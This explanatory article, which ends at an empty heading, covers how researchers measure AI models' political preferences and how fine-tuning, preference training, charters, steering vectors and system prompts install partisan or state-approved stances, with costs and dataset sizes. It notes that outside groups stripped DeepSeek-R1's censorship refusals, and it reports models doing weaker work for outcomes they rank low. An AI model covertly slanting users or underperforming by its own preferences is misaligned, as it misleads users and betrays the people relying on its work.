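# Preference Editing and the Installation of Official or Partisan Values in AI Models

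## What it means to edit a model's preferences

Preference editing means measuring which outcomes an AI model favours and then retraining it to favour different ones. The models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Researchers proposed the practice as a repair after finding that models leaned politically and ranked some people's lives above others', although no developer had intended this. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) retrained a model to match the choices of a "specified target entity", in their case a simulated citizen assembly. A party programme or a state doctrine could also serve as the target. Value installation means deliberately training a model to hold such an official or partisan stance.

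Governments already take an interest in what models favour. Since August 2023, China's licensing rules for generative AI services have required output to uphold core socialist values, the Communist Party's official list of values (Ball and Hackemann, 2026, *Position*). In the United States, Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

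### How a chatbot acquires its behaviour

A language model consists of numbers called weights, usually billions of them, that determine how it responds to any input. Every copy of the model contains them. Pretraining, the first stage of training, sets the weights. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the piece that actually came next more probable, and repeats this over a very large collection of documents. The result, called a base model, continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B the opening "Medicare for All would", referring to a proposal for universal public health insurance in the United States. The model continued with "be a disaster for the American people". It completed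 another opening, "Abortion access in America should be", with "a right, not a privilege".

In post-training, the developer keeps adjusting the same weights with a smaller set of chosen material. This is usually sample answers for the model to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), followed by pairs of answers in which raters have marked the better one. After this stage, the model responded to the Medicare prompt with a neutral description of the proposal, and Tam found that its answers to all 84 test prompts were also even-handed.

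Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and that the base model was never neutral because it had already absorbed the norms and omissions of its data. On this view, fine-tuning does not just add a layer of politeness to a neutral machine. Tam's measurements support the second point. The post-trained Llama still has an internal direction that separates Republican from Democratic text, and in earlier experiments, amplifying the model's internal state along that direction intensified partisan content, though sometimes for the wrong party.

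Two further controls do not change the model's weights. The system prompt is text that a service's operator places before the user's message, for instance to set a role, a tone or a list of topics to avoid. An output filter is separate software that checks what goes into or comes out of the model and blocks or replaces it. Financial Times journalists saw the Chinese chatbot Yi-large show an answer critical of Xi Jinping, which was then replaced by a refusal. Ball and Hackemann presume that a filter caused the change.

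Who can use these controls depends mostly on access and money. In Ball and Hackemann's comparison, changing the pretraining data requires the full training pipeline and a very large budget. It also has the deepest effect, because a model cannot describe an event missing from that data unless someone supplies the facts later. Post-training requires access to the weights and a moderate to high budget. Its effects persist, although further training can erode them. Prompts and filters require only control of the running service, cost comparatively little, and are easy to change.

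With a closed commercial chatbot, one company usually holds all of these controls. With an open-weight model, control is divided, because anyone can download, run and retrain the weights. DeepSeek-R1 is the standard example. According to Lin, its censorship is partly in the weights and partly in filters around the official app. Outside groups downloaded the weights and, by fine-tuning or editing them, reduced the model's political refusals without retraining it from scratch. Governments seldom operate any of these controls themselves and instead influence the companies that do, mainly through law.

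### What researchers mean by a preference

Researchers mostly use the word "preference" without implying that a model has an inner life. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, define a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, and leave aside whether a model feels anything. To find these preferences, a researcher offers a model many pairs of outcomes and records its choices. If the choices are consistent (a model that chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C), the researcher can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.

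A model's consistent preferences may imply little about its motives. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose among outcomes that included policy proposals, and fitted rankings that predicted about 94% of held-out choices. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay or translation won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome high in one run and low in the matching run. Blind judges favoured the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8% of its comparisons. So a model can choose consistently among tax policies without working harder for the one it ranks first.

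A pattern of choices also differs from a stated opinion. When a user asks a model whether to raise a carbon tax, the model's answer is its stated opinion. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, call this a stance and score it as support, neutral or oppose. The pattern appears only over many comparisons between the tax and alternatives such as a subsidy or a spending cut, and it can contradict the opinion. Mazeika and colleagues observed, for example, that GPT-4o may deny favouring one country's people over another's when its choices imply that it does. A refusal differs from both because it gives no direct evidence of how the model would choose, and it may come from a filter that blocked the question before the model received it.

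Bad measurement can make an abstention look like a preference, because many tests accept only "A" or "B". In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "depends" or "equal preference" when comparing abstract values. These answers made up between 48% and 100% of replies, depending on the model. Tam suspects that the left-wing lean reported in many chatbots may partly be a product of the test format, because a model that must agree or disagree with a statement about regulation cannot lay out both sides, as it tends to do when free to write. A report that a model "prefers" higher taxes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the model could answer that it preferred neither option.

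Some preferences emerge without anyone choosing them, and training data is an obvious possible source. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) classified samples from the training sets of three open models. Most documents took no political side. Among those that did, left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones, with the highest ratio in a fine-tuning set. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data and the stances of the models had an average correlation of 0.88, and the correlation was already present in most base models. As Ceron and colleagues point out, this correlation does not establish that the data produced the stances.

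Bhatia and colleagues come closer to identifying a cause because they held the base model constant and changed the data. When they fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and an earlier chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. When they used Alpaca, a synthetic set of general instructions, that probability barely changed, but support for immigration rose by 0.15, even though Alpaca is meant to teach a model to follow instructions.

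Data and rewards may not explain all of a model's preferences. Wang and colleagues found that models choose the shorter version of a tedious task more often than the shorter version of a creative one, although training often rewards them for doing tedious work. They call such preferences emergent, meaning that the training objectives do not easily explain them.

### One tax question at four stages

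Suppose a chatbot's answers to "Should the government raise the carbon tax?" lean in favour, though nobody planned this. Whoever controls a given stage could correct the lean, push the answers towards a chosen side, or stop the model from answering. The cases below are invented.

| Stage | Correct | Slant | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Balance the documents for and against the tax | Keep mainly the documents from one side | Remove documents that discuss the tax |
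| Post-training | Fine-tune on answers that present both cases | Fine-tune on answers that follow the party line | Fine-tune on refusals |
| System prompt | Tell the model to give the main arguments on each side | Tell it to present the increase as settled good policy | Tell it not to discuss taxation |
| Output filter | Send one-sided answers back for rewriting | Replace critical answers with an approved text | Block any exchange that mentions the tax |

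In each row, the tool stays the same and only the content changes. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence of this for post-training. They took 200 US survey questions on which most Republicans give one answer and most Democrats another. From reworded versions of some of them, they built eleven fine-tuning sets, in which the share of Democratic answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They scored each resulting model by the share of Democratic answers among those that matched either party's majority. The scores ran from 0.00 to 0.99.

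A second round of the same fine-tuning on a roughly even mix brought all eleven models back to balance. When trained on ranked pairs of answers instead, a model with an extreme lean needed a clear majority of opposing answers to even out. An uneven mix also produced a model that was more uneven than the mix itself, so a developer trying to correct a lean can install a new one by getting the proportions wrong. The models were fairly small and answered multiple-choice questions, and the effect was weaker on questions the training had not covered.

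### The dual-use worry and a doubt about it

A technology is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Ball and Hackemann apply the term to the whole field of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and call its methods "purpose-agnostic tools". The strongest form of the argument rests on how retraining works. A retraining method needs a model and a target, the set of preferences or answers the model should end up with. The training program measures the gap between the two and adjusts the model's weights to shrink it. This process is the same whether the target came from a representative assembly or a ministry, so any improvement that makes the method cheaper, more accurate or harder for users to get around is available for every target.

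If this is right, the safeguard lies in who picks the target and whether outsiders can check that choice, and no refinement of the method can replace it. Even the method's proponents have not settled who should choose. The Center for AI Safety presented its own researchers' work on retraining preferences in its *AI Safety Newsletter #48*, and added that whose values to encode "remains a critical open problem". Ball and Hackemann ask for outside audits, competition between models and franker discussion of misuse, but they do not want alignment research to stop.

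The strongest reason to doubt that research on preferences helps censors much is that governments and companies could already do all this. A state can keep foreign models out, and Western ones are not available in China. A company can rewrite a prompt. Elon Musk publicly promised to fix answers he disagreed with from his company's chatbot Grok, and its tone soon shifted, apparently because of changes to the system prompt. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that a prompt alone is enough to move most of the value dimensions tested, though a few, such as power and tradition in Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, need deeper intervention. Even the experiment by Liu and colleagues used standard fine-tuning methods.

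This doubt is a strong objection to the claim that preference editing created the power to slant a model, but a weaker one to the claim that it makes slanting more precise, because prompts are imprecise. An instruction to Grok to be more "politically incorrect" also led it to produce antisemitic replies and praise Hitler. Mahajan and colleagues gave models a system prompt that listed their own ranking of sixteen values, and in many cases the models' choices then fitted the ranking worse than before. Copying an open-weight model also copies any stance trained into its weights, but not its system prompt. Preference measurement adds a way to specify a target in detail and check how closely the retrained model matches it, including on questions outside the training set. This is more useful to a ministry that wants a model to argue its case on questions nobody listed in advance than to one content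 with refusals, which has little need for it.

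## How utility control measures a model's preferences and retrains them

Mazeika and colleagues released *Utility Engineering* in February 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, later that year. They call measuring a model's preferences "utility analysis" and retraining them "utility control". Both rely on the same kind of question, so the value of the retraining depends on what that question measures.

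### Choosing between two outcomes

The measurement begins with 500 short descriptions of things that might happen. Some are trivial ("You receive a kayak") and others are political, such as the United States adopting a national carbon tax. A program shows the model two descriptions as options A and B, asks which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, and instructs it to reply with a single letter, with no option to decline.

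The program asks the model to choose between each pair of outcomes 20 times, ten times in each order, because language models choose their words partly at random and their answers can vary. If the model picks the carbon tax in 15 of 20 trials, its preference for the tax is 75%. The program swaps the order because many models favour one letter when the outcomes are close. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option came first. It took the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the fixed letter as a sign of indifference, and averaging the two orders gives each option 50%. Averaging also made the choices of a wide range of models easier to predict, which supports their interpretation.

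Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the program has the model compare only 8,965 of them. It starts with random pairs to roughly estimate the utility of every outcome. It then focuses on pairs whose outcomes have had few comparisons and have similar estimated utilities, because another comparison between outcomes with very different utilities, such as a kayak and an asteroid impact, would add little information.

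### Turning choices into utilities

To turn these rates into one utility per outcome, the method uses a statistical model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who devised it in the 1920s to analyse human judgements. The Thurstonian model treats the utility of an outcome as a bell curve. The curve has a mean μ, which is how highly the AI model ranks the outcome on average, and a variance σ², which is how much that ranking wobbles from one trial to the next. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

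P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Equal means give Φ(0), which is 50%. A wider gap between the means pushes the prediction towards 0% or 100%, and larger variances pull it back towards 50%.

Suppose x is a carbon tax with a mean of 0.8, y is a clean-energy subsidy with a mean of 0.2, and both variances are 0.5. The variances add up to 1, so the formula reduces to Φ(0.6), and the AI model should choose the tax about 73% of the time. In practice, the fitting program starts with the observed choice rates and adjusts all 500 means and 500 variances until the predicted rates are as close as possible to them. Adding 10 to every mean would leave each prediction unchanged, so a utility of 0.8 is meaningful only relative to the other utilities.

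A fit of this kind is informative only if it predicts choices that were not used to make it. The fitted utilities for GPT-4o correctly predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0% of held-out pairs, against 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Across 23 models, the fit was better for more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues also found traces of the ranking inside larger models. A linear formula applied to the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B predicted its choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The same technique performed near chance on the smallest Llama they tested.

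### Where models fall on a political map

For the political part of the study, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 150 US policy proposals in areas such as healthcare, education and immigration. One proposal was to abolish the federal death penalty and encourage the states to follow. They measured each model's utilities for all 150, then did the same for more than 30 political figures and party averages. They had Llama 3.3 70B simulate each politician with an instruction such as "You are Joe Biden."

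Each model and each simulated politician now had a list of 150 utilities. To compare the lists, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the lists differ most. The first direction accounted for 74.0% of the variation and separated left-wing from right-wing politicians, although nobody had labelled it in advance. The second accounted for 8.8%. Most of the AI models were close together along these two directions, which Mazeika and colleagues describe as consistent with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. They also found that more capable models have more similar utilities across all kinds of outcomes, and they suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the reason.

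The clustering is better supported than the models' distance from any particular politician. The simulation reproduces the obvious relationships between politicians. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump. But the politicians' positions are based on how one language model, Llama, portrays them, and its knowledge ends in December 2023. If Llama exaggerates the differences between politicians, they will be too far apart on the map, and the AI models will look more alike than they are.

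### Building a target from simulated citizens

Utility control needs a target, and Mazeika and colleagues got theirs by simulating a citizens' assembly, a body of randomly selected residents who deliberate on a contested question. For every pair of outcomes, the program drew six profiles from 2023 US Census Bureau survey data, each listing age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state of residence. Llama 3.3 70B then chose between the two outcomes six times, once in the role of each person. If two of the six chose the first outcome, the target probability of choosing it was 33%.

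The procedure departs from a real assembly in several ways. The simulated citizens voted separately and never discussed anything. The census data contain no party membership, so the program made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican at random, without regard to the rest of the profile and with no independents. The instructions also treated the parties differently. They told the model "do not assume far left ideologies" for Democrats and "do not assume moderate ideologies" for Republicans. The purpose was probably to offset Llama's own lean, but the effect is that the wording of a prompt helped decide where the centre of this assembly lay. (Whether even a real assembly would be a fair target is a separate question.)

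Six voters are also a noisy sample. If a population were evenly divided on a question, six people drawn from it would still produce a majority of at least four to two about 69% of the time. Some of the majorities in the target data must therefore be due to chance, especially on the divisive questions where an assembly is most useful.

### Retraining the model to match

The researchers edited Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model. They combined 373 outcomes into 12,746 questions and used 10,196 to train the model and 2,550 to test it. The model went through the training questions twice.

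For each question, the training program looks at the probability the model gives to each of the two answer letters and computes a penalty, called a loss. With p as the target share for x and q as the model's current probability of choosing x, the loss is

loss = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This quantity is smallest when q equals p, so training pushes the model towards the assembly's actual proportions. With a target of 33%, the model ends up choosing x about a third of the time. A second penalty is meant to preserve the model's other abilities while its preferences change. As the model reads ordinary instructions and answers from a general dataset, the program compares its internal activity with the original model's and penalises any difference.

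In the earlier example, the unedited model chooses the carbon tax over the subsidy 73% of the time. Suppose the training target is 30% if it follows an assembly's choices, and 2% if a party committee that opposes the tax sets it. For either target, if the variances stay at 0.5, the Thurstonian formula gives the difference in means that a new measurement should find after successful training.

| Source of the target | Share choosing the tax | Difference in means (μx − μy) |
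|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 73% | 0.60 |
| Assembly | 30% | −0.52 |
| Party committee | 2% | −2.05 |

The committee's target is further from the starting point, so reaching it may take more training or do more damage elsewhere in the model. Otherwise the two edits differ only in the column of target probabilities.

A committee could use a language model to fill in that column for thousands of questions instead of doing it by hand. The same language model produced the assembly's votes when prompted with a profile and the political map when prompted with a politician's name. The formula converts a simulated senator's utility list into a target probability for every pair of proposals on it. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that others could misuse the techniques "to instill harmful values", but judge that the benefits outweigh the risk. In the checklist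 NeurIPS requires, they state that they anticipate no risks from releasing their data or models.

### How much the edit changed

Before the edit, Llama's preferred option matched the assembly's majority on 73.2% of the test questions. Afterwards it matched on 90.6%, so the edit removed about two thirds of the disagreements. This is a large change for a method as simple as a single round of fine-tuning on one small model.

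The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the researchers split the data by question and each outcome appears in about 68 questions on average. An outcome in a test question had almost certainly appeared in training, paired with something else. The 90.6% result shows that the model learned the assembly's ranking and could apply it to new pairings, but it is weaker evidence about outcomes that were not in the training data. It also covers all the test questions together, so it does not measure agreement on politics separately. The evidence on politics is the map, where the edited Llama moved away from the cluster of other models. Mazeika and colleagues call the bias "visibly reduced" and treat the shift as a sign that the edit generalises.

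Another test checked whether the model's utilities still matched its answers to open questions, such as which painting it would save from a fire in a particular museum. Utility maximisation, the share of answers that named the option with the highest utility, fell from 36.6% before the edit to 30.0% after it. The paper describes it as mostly preserved. But even before the edit, Llama scored far below the largest models in the study, which reached over 60%. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to install a doctrine, because users rarely ask a chatbot to choose between A and B. An edit that changed those choices but not the model's essays would achieve little. The edit might affect a larger model's prose more, but the published experiment covers only this small one.

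### Are the measured utilities real preferences?

Critics accept that the choices fit a ranking but dispute what the ranking represents. Mahajan and colleagues object that a forced choice can turn an abstention into a preference. The indifference argument partly answers this, because a model that always says A ends up at 50%. But if a model would have answered "it depends" and picks the same outcome in both orders when forced to choose, the Thurstonian fit still records a firm preference.

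The wording of the questions can also affect the measured preferences. Mazeika and colleagues tested seven languages, varied the punctuation, the phrasing of the question and the labels on the options, and placed the questions in the middle of long software engineering tasks. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated across these variations. But these changes don't alter the meaning of the outcomes, and a change that clarifies the meaning can have a much larger effect.

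The study's most widely quoted result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the model's choices between saving different numbers of people in different countries. A critic who reran the released code suspected that the model was comparing two pieces of good news, without assuming that choosing one group meant losing the other. The critic obtained a ratio of about 6.2 to 1 with the original wording and about 1.7 to 1 when each option also stated who would die, although the order of the countries stayed the same. The lead author replied that the outcomes were meant to be read as news, and that the longer options describe different states of the world, so it is unsurprising that their utilities differ. He also agreed that a model has no single utility function, and reported that letting a model reason before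 answering brings the ratios much closer to 1.

After that exchange, the ranking seems more reliable than the numbers attached to it. The ranking may be enough for an auditor who wants to know which way a model leans. Utility control needs more than a ranking because its targets are probabilities, and a model that matches them under one wording may miss them under another.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the ranking more strictly in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from the original study and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming seven-step ladders. A model that prefers a modest religious-freedom law to some unrelated outcome should also prefer a stronger version of that law to the same outcome. The models compared every step of 100 ladders with 30 fixed alternatives, again with 20 trials per pair. On average across 16 model configurations, only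 59.5% of the resulting preference sequences rose from the weakest step to the strongest without a dip. The models could tell which version was stronger, since they chose it 97.3% of the time when they compared two steps of a ladder directly.

Failures were most common on contested subjects. Without reasoning, the models kept the right order in 38% of sequences about personal freedom and 40% of those about religion, compared with 68% of those about life and species. Reasoning raised the last figure to 89% but barely changed the other two. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training data. If so, the method is least reliable on the questions a government or party would most want to control.

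The ladder test is deliberately strict, counting even one small dip in seven steps as a failure. But it counts a flat line as a success, which probably inflates the score of Claude Opus 4.6, whose choices changed little from step to step. The results do not show that the preferences are just noise, since position on the ladder helped predict choices the researchers had held back, and did so much better than a shuffled ladder. They do undermine the claim that coherence grows with scale, because GPT-5.4 Mini kept the order more often than the full GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning.

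### From choices to behaviour

A model's choices might be perfectly ordered and still have no influence on anything else it does, as Zhou and Ackerman's essay competition suggests. *Do LLMs Have Desires*, a plain-language account of the experiment, reports a political exception. Where the gap in preference between two outcomes was widest, work for the preferred one won more often, entirely because of the policy proposals. The models seemed to do worse work for policies they ranked very low, but no better work for policies they ranked high. They also wrote worse essays and proposals when success would fund something plainly harmful, such as research on ethnically targeted bioweapons.

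Games produce a similar mismatch. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' preferences in questionnaires with those implied by their moves in strategic games. Every model placed a high value on environmental outcomes in the questionnaires, but the moves implied a much lower value for those outcomes and less concern for the other player's payoff.

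There is also evidence on the other side. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that how long models persisted with a task that would lead to a donation depended on who would receive the money. Slama and colleagues (2026), whom Zhou and Ackerman themselves cite, found that measured preferences predicted which donations a model recommended and which requests it refused, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

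These results suggest that measured utilities predict a model's advice and refusals better than its effort. This makes them weak evidence that a chatbot wants a carbon tax, but that matters much less to someone trying to shape public opinion, who only needs the model to recommend the policy. The dispute over whether the preferences are real therefore bears mainly on fears that AI systems will pursue goals of their own. For value installation, the useful question is how far an edit to forced choices carries over into ordinary answers, and the assembly experiment's only direct measurement of this is the fall in utility maximisation.

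### Later work on measurement and control

Most of the follow-up work has reused the measurement method. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) used the Thurstonian method to measure models' preferences about education. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reviews work by Ren and colleagues (2026), who moved from hypothetical states of the world to what they call models' "experienced utility." Linear formulas applied to the models' internal activity predicted their choices with 82.9% accuracy, close to the 84.6% achieved by fitting the choices directly. This supports the earlier finding that a model's internal activity tracks its preference ranking, but does not show whether the model experiences anything.

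The later work closest to utility control concerns moral reasoning. *Where Paths Split* (2026) describes a way to set how far a model's answers follow utilitarian reasoning, which judges an act by its consequences, or deontological reasoning, which judges it by duties and rules. On a scale where higher numbers mean more utilitarian answers, the method moved a Llama model to 0.84 at one extreme and 0.20 at the other. Intermediate settings usually came within five percentage points of the requested level. Vicuna, another model tested, reached only 0.61 at the utilitarian end. The method differs from the assembly edit, and a broad moral outlook is simpler to specify than positions on 150 policies, but the results support the idea that a developer can ask for a particular degree of a value and get roughly that degree.

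Ajayi and colleagues also propose using their ladder scores as a reward in training, so that a model learns to keep its preferences in order when the details of a choice change. They aim to make AI agents more predictable and so easier to trust. Combined with utility control, the same reward could make an installed preference hold across variations of a choice that the target didn't include.

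## Other methods of training in a political stance, and what they cost

Utility control retrains a model on forced choices. The experiment with a simulated citizen assembly did not show how far such an edit carries over into ordinary answers. Most other methods train the answers directly. Some are older than utility control and cheap enough for one person to use.

### Fine-tuning on partisan text

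David Rozado, a researcher who studies political bias in chatbots, built an early model with a deliberate political stance within three months of ChatGPT's release. He considered ChatGPT's answers left-wing and wanted a model that leaned the other way. Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023) quotes his account of fine-tuning a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family to favour traditional family values, low taxes and light regulation. According to a copy of his post on the forum Scanalyst, the training set held 5,282 pairs of prompts and answers, and he enlarged it by having another OpenAI model reword the examples.

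Rozado's Manhattan Institute brief, *The Perils of Political and Demographic Biases Embedded in AI Systems*, put the computing cost of RightWingGPT at $300 and reported that the model consistently gave right-leaning answers to political questions. He could afford to train the model but not to host it for the public. He later made a left-wing and a right-wing version of GPT-3.5 Turbo for about $2,000 in total. *How Chatbots became Political* names The New Yorker as a source for the left-wing version and National Review as a source for the right-wing one.

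A model fine-tuned on chosen answers picks up their style as well as their politics. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) ran into this problem in *PoliTune* when they used right-leaning posts from Truth Social and left-leaning posts from Reddit. Training on the posts alone was an inefficient way to shift a model. They then had a larger model, Llama 3 70B, pick out the clearly partisan posts and write an instruction that each could answer. The resulting 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples were enough to move a small Llama model in either direction on the Political Compass, a quiz that scores economic and social views, but the answers were often poor. When asked for its ideology, the left-leaning version of another model, Mistral 7B, replied that it was a libertarian and ended with the stray words "can't afford it".

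The training ran on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip used to train most models. Agiza and colleagues reduced the computing resources needed by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of extra weights.

By 2026, researchers were getting broad shifts from far fewer examples. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. They trained one version on free-market answers and another on left-wing answers to the same questions, all written in dry academic prose that passed content moderation. They then asked the models about ten other subjects, from criminal justice to cultural taste, and had a language model score each answer from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). The average score fell by 0.19 for the free-market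 version and rose by 0.17 for the left-wing one. In a simpler two-option test, the free-market version chose the left-wing option 23% of the time and the left-wing version chose it 84% of the time. Fine-tuning on 50 examples of workplace advice that explained individual problems in structural terms moved the score 0.15 to the left.

The size of the effect depends on the model and the test. The same economics data moved Google's open-weight Gemma 3 12B by only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. On questions from US opinion surveys, GPT-4.1's partisan score changed only slightly, from 0.05 to 0.01 or 0.07. The training took little compute. Training sixteen versions of Gemma took about 1.3 hours on one GPU. For GPT-4.1, the final round of testing processed about 63 times as many tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) as the training of all 22 versions.

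### Training on pairs of answers

Preference optimisation trains a chatbot on pairs of answers to the same question, with a label marking the better one. Developers originally trained a separate reward model to predict the labels, then used reinforcement learning to push the chatbot towards answers with a high predicted reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

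Call the preferred answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻. For each of them, the training program compares π, the probability the model now gives that answer, with π₀, the probability the original model gave it:

m = β [log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))]

loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

As the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one, the margin m grows and the loss falls. The constant β controls how closely the method holds the model to its original behaviour.

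Nothing in the formula depends on what the answers say. Swapping the labels turns m into −m, so the loss becomes −log σ(−m), which falls when the model shifts probability the other way. The updates to the weights make the reversal explicit. With the original labels, each update moves the weights in the direction

β σ(−m) [∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)]

where ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. With the labels swapped, the direction is

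β σ(m) [∇log π(y⁻) − ∇log π(y⁺)]

At the start of training, π equals π₀, so m is 0 and both σ(m) and σ(−m) are one half. The first update towards one stance is therefore the exact opposite of the first update towards the other.

The two finished models need not be mirror images, because the original model may already lean one way. In theory, training multiplies the model's original odds of giving one answer over another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in reward implied by the labels. Suppose a chatbot supports a carbon tax in 80% of its answers, or odds of 4 to 1, and the labels are strong enough to change those odds by a factor of 8. Training on labels that favour the tax raises support to 97%, while reversing the labels lowers it to 33%. Anyone working against a model's existing lean therefore needs stronger preference data to reach an equally firm stance.

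Agiza and colleagues used this method for their second set of models, with 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning pairs. For each instruction, Llama 3 70B wrote one answer in line with the target party and one in line with its opponent. On Joe Biden's policies, the preferred answer in the right-leaning set describes "devastating consequences" and the rejected one "positive consequences". Swapping the preferred and rejected answers would produce a left-leaning dataset. The models trained on pairs wrote structured paragraphs, while the earlier ones rambled. The evidence for the political shift is weaker, since part of it comes from GPT-4's scores for a list of five prompts, one of which appears twice.

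### Written charters and synthetic documents

A language model can also supply the labels by following a written charter. The developer writes a set of principles, has the chatbot produce two answers to each question, and has a model pick the answer that fits the principles better. The developer then uses the labeled pairs for preference training. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, developed a well-known version called constitutional AI. Rafailov and colleagues note that people supply only a text rubric in this line of work, which has aimed at qualities such as safety and harmlessness. A political charter would work the same way. PoliTune came close to using one: it prompted Llama 3 70B with a single sentence stating which party to support, and the model then wrote thousands of examples.

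A charter makes the target easy to revise. If a party changes its position on the carbon tax, its developers can edit one line and generate new pairs. The weak point is the labelling model's interpretation of the principles. If a charter calls only for "responsible" energy policy, the labelling model's own political lean may determine whether that includes a carbon tax.

Synthetic documents are ordinary-looking texts, such as news reports or encyclopedia entries, that a developer has a language model write and that all presuppose some claim. The developer trains the chatbot to predict them word by word, as in pretraining, so that it will absorb the claim as background knowledge. PoliTune's poor results with bare posts suggest that documents alone may be a slow way to change how a chatbot answers questions.

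Documents may still supply a character for later training to bring out. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origins of internal features that control harmful behaviour in four open-weight models. They found recurring stories about villains and domination in the text that matched these features. A model could probably learn to talk like a loyal party member from synthetic documents if it can learn how a villain talks from ordinary ones.

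### Steering vectors

Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it reads and writes, without changing its weights. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, found a political direction in the activations of three small open-weight models. They prompted each model to generate a statement by each of 552 US politicians and recorded its activations. They then fitted linear formulas that used these activations to predict each politician's position on a liberal-conservative scale based on voting records. The formulas, fitted only to politicians, also predicted the slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80. This makes it unlikely that the models had just memorised the politicians' scores.

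To steer a model, they added the direction to its activations at every word:

new activation = old activation + α s θ

Here θ is the direction, s is the activation's usual variation, and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the text towards conservative views and a negative one towards liberal views. Across 1,134 short essays on nine issues, steering strength correlated with political slant. The correlation reached 0.61 for Llama 2 and about 0.4 for the other two models. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and less well on free speech and trust in science. When α was above 30 or below −30, the text became incoherent or incomplete.

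Even moderate steering can produce falsehoods. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, derived a partisan direction from 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and used it to steer Llama 3.1 8B on 150 prompts. When steered to the right, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the view to a real Republican congressman, though Tam could find no such statement. Steering sometimes failed to change the stance. When steered to the right on repealing Obamacare, the model still argued against repeal and cited medical associations. Removing the direction did not guarantee neutrality either, as the model then completed the Medicare prompt with "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several directions, or that later stages of the computation restore it.

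Post-training can also block some kinds of steering. In the later comparison of Llama's base and post-trained versions, Tam isolated five narrower features, including one for attacks on Biden, that were sometimes active in the base model but never in the post-trained one. Steering with such features made the base model's answers partisan but left the post-trained model's balanced. So a developer who finds a political feature in one version of a model can't assume that steering with it will work in the next.

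### System prompts

A system prompt can match fine-tuning on the subject the prompt covers. Graham and colleagues placed five of their training examples in GPT-4.1's system prompt instead of training on them. On new economics questions, the free-market examples moved the model's score 0.22 to the right, compared with 0.23 for fine-tuning. A short description of a free-market economist moved it 0.35, although the researchers judged that such descriptions changed the tone more than the underlying ideology.

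Prompts were less reliable on other subjects. Across the same ten subjects, left-wing examples in the prompt produced on average about 78% of the shift that fine-tuning did, but free-market examples produced only about 5%. On criminal justice, the free-market examples moved the answers to the left. Graham and colleagues observe that the gap is largest where safety training would normally suppress the answer. An operator whose politics conflict with the model's usual answers may therefore have to state a position on every subject.

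### Side effects of narrow training

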